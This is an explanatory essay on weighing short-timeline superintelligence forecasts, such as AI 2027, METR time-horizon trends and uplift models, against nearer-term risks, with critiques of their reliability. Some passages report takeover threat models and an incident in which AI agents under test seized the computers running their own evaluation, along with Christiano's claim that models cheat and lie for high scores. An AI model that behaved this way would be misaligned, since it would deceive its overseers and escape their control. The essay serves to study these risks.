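# How to weigh short-timeline superintelligence forecasts against nearer-term AI and societal risks

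## The question and the terms it needs

Some governments, foundations and researchers must decide how much of their limited budgets to spend on the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. That danger may arrive in two years, in thirty, or never, while other harms are already happening. Some forecasters expect superintelligence, or the last steps before it, within a few years, and argue that preparing for it should come before almost everything else. Critics reply that nobody can test such forecasts in time to use them, or that people suffering today have a stronger claim to those budgets.

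The disagreement sharpened in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI able to take over AI research from humans would likely exist at some point in 2027. In the same month, Ramez Naam argued nearly the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Drawing on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he argued that the systems manage far shorter tasks on real work than the forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. Opinion also varies among people who fear the worst, though most of them still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

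### What the words mean

The definition of superintelligence above is close to the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Others use the word for much less capable systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US law proposed by Sanders and Casar, applies it to any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The US executive branch now applies it to all AI. An order of 29 September 2026, described in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers everything in the old legal definition, which was a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions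 for goals that people set, and would seem to include spam filters. Readers of federal documents on "SI" therefore have to work out which meaning is intended.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though its boundary is blurry. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they later agree that they have climbed above it, and the idea of the cloud helped them plan their route. Ord thinks AI has reached this blurry boundary. He cites a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that the best current systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

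Definitions of advanced AI differ so much that a forecast date means little without one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which requires intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. Anthropic and Erdil disagree about how fast AI will progress, but their dates also differ partly because they are forecasting different events.

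The AI Futures Project defines separate milestones for this reason. Its *superhuman AI researcher*, or SAR, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Its *top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed several other meanings of "timeline" in his newsletter, thezvi, including the time until AI has some effect in the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until everyone is dead.

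A *short timeline* is a forecast that puts superintelligence, or a stated step towards it, within a decade or two, and often within a few years. Ord cites an observation by the policy researcher Helen Toner that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short" meant ten to twenty years. Many people who are now considered to have long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The word "permanent" excludes most historical disasters. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu killed 50 to 100 million people, but humanity recovered from both. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for events on this scale, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. Humanity could not recover from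 an existential catastrophe, so it would have no chance to learn from the mistake and build better safeguards.

*Nearer-term risks* are harms that are happening now, or that people expect soon, and that don't require superintelligence. Some come from AI, such as a lender's algorithm wrongly turning down applicants from one group, or a driverless car crashing. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database documents over 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Other nearer-term risks have nothing to do with AI, such as a new flu pandemic, a war between nuclear powers, or the poverty that kills children every day. The label is slightly misleading about dates, because if the forecasters of November 2026 are right, superintelligence could arrive before much of the damage from climate change.

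The last term is *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim given what they know. A credence of 30% in superintelligence by some date is how strongly one person expects it, and another person with the same evidence may assign 5% or 80%. The figure is not a measured frequency, because there are no past cases to count.

### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says "superintelligence is the biggest risk we face" has usually answered three questions at once. When might it arrive? How likely is it to cause a catastrophe if it does? And how much would a particular action change that? The answers multiply:

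**risk removed = chance of arrival by a date × chance of catastrophe, given arrival × share of that risk the action removes**

Suppose a foundation puts the chance that superintelligence arrives by some date at 30%, and the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 10%. Assuming the catastrophe would follow directly on arrival, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3%. A grant that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower it by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, from 3% to 2.97%. Whether that reduction is worth the money depends on the grant's cost, how bad the catastrophe would be, and what else the money could buy.

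News about timelines most directly affects the estimated chance of arrival. Suppose the foundation reads a forecast and doubles that chance to 60%, but also learns that the grant would remove only a thousandth of the risk. The grant's expected reduction in risk is now 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.001, or 0.006 percentage points, a fifth of the earlier estimate. So a person can, without contradiction, become much more worried about superintelligence and less willing to fund a given project. Conversely, a sceptic who gives arrival only a 5% chance may still back a cheap measure that would remove half the risk.

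The three numbers are also linked, because the danger and the grant's effect can both depend on when AI arrives. For example, the 30% might consist of a 10% chance of arrival within two years and a 20% chance of arrival later, and the grant might pay for a three-year training programme for safety researchers. If AI arrives within two years, the programme will have done nothing, so only the later 20% counts. The result is then 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.02 percentage points, a third less than before. Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because people have had less time to prepare. In that case, the 10% should be higher for the early years and perhaps lower for the late ones. A careful planner therefore calculates each period separately and adds the results.

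"Catastrophe" needs to be defined as carefully as "arrival". After the AI Futures Project's update, its co-author Eli Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer control its future within three to twelve months. According to thezvi, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. A reader who mistakes the probability of a gradual loss of influence for the probability of extinction makes a large error, even if the arithmetic is right.

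A harm that has already begun has a probability of 1. How bad it will get and how much an action would help are still uncertain, but past programmes often give some evidence on both. There are no past cases of superintelligence, so people have had to guess how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how much an action would help. Much of the disagreement over priorities is about how to compare estimates based on these guesses with estimates based on measurements.

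### Reading a forecast that names a year

Forecasts of AI usually lean to one side. The event cannot happen before today, but it might take a very long time, so the probabilities bunch up in the next few years and then trail off over decades. Imagine a forecaster who allows only six possible dates:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
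| 2031 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 15% | 70% |
| 2040 | 15% | 85% |
| 2060 | 15% | 100% |

Three valid summaries of this forecast give dates up to nine years apart. The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2027. The *median*, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2031, when the running total of the probabilities first passes 50%. The *mean*, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2036.

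The tail also affects the mean, mode and median differently. Moving the last 15% from 2060 to 2160 raises the mean to 2051 but doesn't change the mode or median. Moving it to "never" leaves the mean undefined, because "never" can't be averaged with years. Forecasters therefore tend to quote medians.

In this table, the forecast event has a one-in-four chance of happening in 2027. That is high enough to take seriously, but it still means the event probably won't happen that year. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the likeliest year without expecting the event to happen then.

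Real forecasts have the same shape. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Forethought describes it, the forecast peaked at 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (the range that leaves a 10% chance at either end) ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood all this would sum it up as having no idea when such AI will arrive, which he thinks is a better summary than "four years".

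Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, on the year they then thought most likely (the mode), but their median forecasts were later. When the group revised its forecasts around the turn of 2026, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians for AGI instead. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His forecast did slip by two or three years, but that is less than a comparison with 2027 would suggest.

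Since then the group has moved sharply the other way. Lifland and colleagues now call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "likely", and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he worries that some people have begun to treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than only a possibility.

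### Forecasts with a condition attached

The November forecast for 2027 is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is a *conditional forecast*, one that applies only if the stated condition holds. To turn it into an unconditional forecast, a reader also needs to know how likely the condition is and what the forecast would be if it fails.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down, and a 10% chance if companies or governments do. If the forecaster also thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance of arrival by that date is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.45, or 45%. A headline that gives the 60% figure without its condition overstates the forecaster's overall estimate.

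A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60% and the 10% separately, because the difference between them is the forecaster's estimate of how much a slowdown would change the chance of arrival by that date. The 45% is of little use for this decision because it already includes a guess about what the government will do.

### Four positions

Four broad answers to the question of priorities have serious defenders.

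- **Superintelligence first.** Superintelligence may be only a few years away, the world is not ready for it, and so work on making it safe, or on delaying it, should come ahead of other causes.
- **No policy on such probabilities.** These numbers rest on judgement with no track record behind it, and the usual checks on a forecaster, such as scoring rules (formulas that grade probabilities against what then happened), cannot deliver a verdict before the decisions fall due, so governments should not base costly policy on them.
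- **Documented harms first.** People whom AI, disease, poverty or war is hurting now have a claim that a speculative future danger cannot outrank, and society knows far more about how to help them.
- **A small chance is enough.** Nobody needs to believe in a short timeline at all, because when the stakes include everyone alive and everyone who might live later, even a low probability of catastrophe can carry a very large expected value (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up).

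## The case that superintelligence may be near and should come first

People who put superintelligence first argue that it may arrive soon and that losing control of it would be irreversible. The measured abilities of AI systems are rising steeply, and these systems have begun to help build their successors, which could make the rise steeper still. The work that might prevent a loss of control, such as learning how to give an AI reliable goals or how to stop a foreign state from stealing it, may take longer than the time left. On this view, superintelligence should come first because a government can return later to almost any other problem it neglects, though perhaps after terrible harm.

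These forecasters have relied most on a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland used 4.5, down from the 5.5 months both had used earlier. If the time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours in two years.

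### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project turned this argument into a story. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI takes over its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. In one ending, which The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* summarises, an all-powerful AI wipes out humanity to make room for its infrastructure. In the other, the AI gets the goals its makers intended, and power passes to a small group of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander considered "technofeudalism" a fair word for that society.

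In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the heads of AI companies kept saying AGI would arrive within three years, while the public saw chatbots that could do little more than a Google search. The month-by-month story was meant to supply the missing steps between those chatbots and AGI. He also said that forecasts of this kind usually end in humiliation. He expected slower progress than the story describes and suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he thought about four in five possible futures would move more slowly.

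A story is not evidence for its own dates. Those came from a separate model, which the group replaced in December 2025.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, which the group describes in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), produces dates for a ladder of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
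| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research, with judgement as good as its best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed that best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

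Progress up the ladder depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains its next AI with three times the computing power, and better algorithms let each chip do the work of two, effective compute rises sixfold. The forecasters can therefore measure the gains from new data centres and better algorithms on one scale.

To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it would take. Nobody has built one, so they anchor the estimate to something measurable. In the original version, they extended the time-horizon trend and guessed how long a horizon would be enough to replace a coding staff. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one year, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The difference between one year and three is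 about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change brings the date forward by roughly six months, if nothing else changes.

The model also allows the trend to speed up or slow down. Shortages of investment, chips or electricity could slow it, while AI that helps with research would speed it up. The authors also expect growth to be *superexponential*, with each doubling coming more easily than the last. They reason that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, and that the time horizon must then grow towards infinity.

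The second stage runs from the automated coder to the SAR. Automated coders can write experiments very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running, and the company needs chips to run them. Skill at choosing directions and learning from results is called *research taste*. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it improves, and how much the shortage of chips slows research.

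In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, and the forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Better research taste gets more out of every experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Five doublings would take under 17 months if each later one took 0.7 times as long as the last, but almost 45 months if each took 1.2 times as long.

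With Lifland's inputs, the model's middle case in December 2025 was that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings sped up instead. Growth in the supply of chips makes the overall pace faster than this, but the outcomes still range from superintelligence within months of the SAR to an acceleration that stalls until companies build more computers.

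The authors run the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. They acknowledge that only some inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They then adjust the results by judgement. In December Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

### From task length to uplift

Time horizon turned out to be a poor basis for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. The forecasters could not agree on what horizon an automated coder needs, or on how strongly the trend curves upwards. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one input that controls the curve could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049, so the forecast mostly reflects that uncertain input.

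In August 2026 the group added a different anchor, coding *uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that can grow steadily is the part above 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate, and ask when it reaches the level of an automated coder:

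**months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's middle guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. An illustrative extrapolation from these guesses follows.

| Months after August 2026 | Uplift − 1 | Coding uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2x |
| 5 | 2 | 3x |
| 10 | 4 | 5x |
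| 15 | 8 | 9x |
| 20 | 16 | 17x |
| about 21 | 19 | 20x |

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. The inputs are all open to doubt, but some affect the date more than others. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the date slips by about a year, to May 2029. If the doubling time is ten months rather than five, the wait doubles and the date slips to early 2030.

The growth rate therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and the data behind it are thin. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This was lengthened to 3.5 months because the latest model in the series was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees of an AI company probably overrate how much its product helps them. If they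 always report twice the true gain, the growth rate stays the same and the forecast date moves back by only one doubling, or five months. But if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm spreads, the growth rate will be overestimated.

Unlike this formula, the full model shortens the doubling time as AI takes over the last coding tasks. The group also tried a third anchor, the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the group found mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges in a note that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Their final medians also differed, with Kokotajlo at November 2027, Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Lifland left a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070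 or never.

### The forecast of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, the differences had narrowed sharply. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR was likely in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown.

The biggest cause was a METR assessment of Anthropic, which put the company's AI progress at about twice its historical rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. For that to happen, AI must be speeding up the staff's work by considerably more than 1.7 times, because engineers who work faster still have to wait for the same chips. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November.

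The authors then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research uplift from each extra point on a combined benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
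| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

They also used a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

The five dates agree well but aren't independent, because much of the evidence comes from one company, either through METR's assessment or through the company's own staff and charts. The earliest date also comes from an odd procedure. Before November, the authors expected at least 96% of simulated futures to show a smaller speed-up than METR's figures imply. They have now discarded those runs and are forecasting from the few that remain. This is sensible if METR's estimate is right and the model is sound, but the remaining runs could be misleading if the estimate is too high or the speed-up has a cause that the model leaves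 out.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They looked into why their August model had missed the speed-up but found no firm answer. They also say that staff reports of uplift may be too optimistic. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall acceleration.

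### Christiano's warning and Mowshowitz's partial agreement

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in the same month. He co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself in a Toronto lecture, he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He saw a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

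He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person could no more stop them than a lone citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die. Even if nobody did, he would consider it the end of human self-determination, which is why he treats it as a loss that humanity could not repair.

Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect companies to do quite that. He also told the audience that such numbers are not based on a model or a set of past cases, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

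*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them. These figures are roughly consistent, since one third multiplied by one half is about 17%.

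The METR assessment and AI's growing success on research problems in mathematics and computer science had changed Christiano's mind that autumn. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. Machine learning is messier than mathematics, and its experiments compete for computing power, whereas a proof needs no experiment. But AI companies are spending far more to automate their own research than anyone ever spent on automating mathematics. Christiano also admitted that his clearest past forecasting error was to expect progress to be slower than it was. That makes his view more persuasive than that of someone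 who had predicted 2027 all along, but he was responding to some of the same evidence as the AI Futures Project, so his agreement adds less than independent evidence would.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks they came late. He argues in thezvi that the METR assessment was about what anyone should have expected, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He thinks forecasters who moved sharply in November were catching up with evidence they should already have used. If he is right, the speed of the revision was due more to the forecasters' delay than to a sudden change in AI.

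Zvi Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates greatly change when it reaches a given point, and past observations are noisy. In *AI #195*, on 19 November, he wrote that if trends continue, we might have AI able to do all remote work or to overthrow governments within a year, and added, "We also might not."

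### An early critique and what the later models fixed

The most detailed attack on the original *AI 2027* timelines model dates from June 2025. Its author, a computational physicist who goes by titotal, had worked through the model's code, and objected first to the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability to a superexponential trend in which every doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. The doublings therefore took 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. A series like this has a finite sum:

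**4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months**

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so AI passes every possible threshold before then, whether it is a month or a trillion years, no matter how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely date for superhuman coding was still in the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also gave weight to slower curves. Since the most likely date barely depends on what AI can do now, the forecast is hardly an extrapolation from current capabilities.

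The authors expected doublings to get easier because, they argued, going from week-long to year-long projects takes few new skills, and fewer than going from hour-long to week-long ones. titotal doubted this, arguing that an amateur with good tutorials can often finish a week-long project, while a year-long one needs long experience, and that AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long work to learn from. Neither side had measurements to settle the question.

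titotal then showed how little the data could settle. METR had published only 11 data points. Two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted those points about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another objection was that the model overstated how much AI was already speeding up research. When titotal applied the model's formula for this speedup to past years, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

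Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, agreed with parts of it and promised changes to the write-up, though he disagreed on questions of method. In a revised model, he treated the shrinkage of the doubling time as uncertain instead of fixing it at 10%. The forecasters also said in their defence that they preferred a second, more elaborate model, in which the time-horizon curve was only one component. titotal thought the second model was worse. It used the same curve, and although its method began with a trend fitted to a benchmark of research tasks, the forecasters entered their own dates for that step. Lifland replied that the fitted trend had informed those dates.

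The AI Futures Model of December 2025 addressed the objection about research speed-ups most fully. The AI Futures Project conceded that its old model had not properly accounted for diminishing returns to research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to superhuman coding. Correcting how the model handled AI-assisted research moved the forecast date about two years later, and other changes added up to three more years.

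The shape of the curve was still a problem in February 2026, as METR's 21-year range showed. Anchoring the forecast to uplift addresses much of this problem. The simple version doesn't assume a date when ability becomes infinite, and halving the present gain delays the forecast automated coder by a predictable amount, one doubling time. But the objection that several curves can fit the same few points applies at least as strongly to uplift, because the main data series covers only seven months of staff surveys at one company.

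titotal's criticisms mostly suggested that the model's forecasts were too fast, but the surprise of November 2026 showed that its successor's were too slow, if METR is right about Anthropic. That should worry anyone who took the criticisms as a reason to expect a long wait. It also supports titotal's complaint that the model had little empirical validation, because a large error in either direction counts against a model.

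### What the argument needs besides a date

Even if a company has a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the case for putting superintelligence first depends on how dangerous superintelligence's arrival would be and how much early action would help.

Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow almost the same course, except that the AI would also treat humans as obstacles and try to control far more than a test.

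Much of the argument depends on that exception. Zvi thinks Christiano's reasoning is sound but suspects that many people don't believe an incident like this could grow into a takeover. He lists several ways it might not: the AI could collect its reward and lose interest, it could judge the risk too great, or people could notice while they could still reverse the damage. A reader who finds these outcomes likely can accept the whole timeline and still put the chance of catastrophe far below 50%.

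A very short timeline makes some of the case for early action harder to make, because slow research would finish too late. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. Many who prioritize superintelligence risk, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, therefore want to slow development to gain time for this research.

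Slowing down needs preparation too. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the finished model. Christiano fears that a company which built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety would lose it to a leak or theft. The company would then face a rival with the same system and fewer scruples, and could no longer safely wait. If he is right, companies have to secure their models before they reach the point where they would want to stop. Better security would also be worth having if superintelligence took until 2040, so it meets Mowshowitz's requirement that any plan should work if the crucial events come in 2027 and should not fail if they come later.

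## The case that such probabilities should not guide policy

Christiano told his Toronto audience that any figure for the chance of an AI takeover is somebody's subjective opinion, but he still thought the danger serious enough to act on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for their evidence. Yet they think people readily accept a figure for AI catastrophe because probabilities usually come from a sound method, and it is easy to forget that this one might not.

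They argue that the existing estimates of existential risk from AI lack the support a government needs before it imposes burdens on people. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, and they largely agree that a unique event can have a probability.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster cannot justify these probabilities to a sceptic by showing how often similar events have happened, by reasoning from a theory of how the event comes about, or by pointing to a record of good forecasts.

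Car insurers estimate risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Forecasters call such a comparison group a *reference class*. The choice of class is partly arbitrary, since an insurer could compare a driver with others in the same city or others of the same age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimates might differ by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had left the euro when forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would, though the psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could still compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps much with the two main unknowns, whether anyone can build superintelligence and whether people would lose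 control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust contains it. Astronomers can do something similar with asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relationship between size and frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

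Forecasters of AI have no such physics to rely on. Some have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by assuming it needs as much as the human brain, and then guessing how much the brain uses. Even if both guesses were right, they would not help predict whether people will lose control of AI. The AI Futures Project's later model is far more detailed, but it has the same gap, because it only forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities.

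Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good record on other questions probably doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, which is unlike anything that forecasters have a record on. Similarly, if someone who had called many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections probably doesn't carry over to aliens.

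They add that even a long track record would barely reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower and the true chance otherwise. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would need to make about a trillion.

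Those totals overstate the problem because they come from comparing average scores on two different sets of questions, and the average includes the 99% of questions on which the second forecaster does nothing wrong. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A direct check with only a few hundred questions could therefore expose someone who keeps saying 1% when the true chance is one in a million. But those questions would have to be about other subjects, and a sceptic could again doubt that the result applies to AI, so the example of the election forecaster is a better argument than the hundred million forecasts.

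Without any of these supports, informed people disagree widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

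Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. A forecaster who thinks the true chance could equally well be 1%, one in 10,000 or one in a million can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value may better express what the forecaster believes. Even if so, policymakers comparing expected costs and benefits need the average, so this is not a reason for them to revise the figure downwards.

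### How a question can change its own answer

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds some problems that Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss. One is that the answers can depend on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people from the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the number in "1 in X". The researchers had changed only how they asked, but the median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two answers must be wildly wrong.

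A wish to seem modest can also distort an estimate. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to guess the chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to say he is 99% sure it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high. Ed has mistaken his ignorance of the probability for a reason to think it is substantial.

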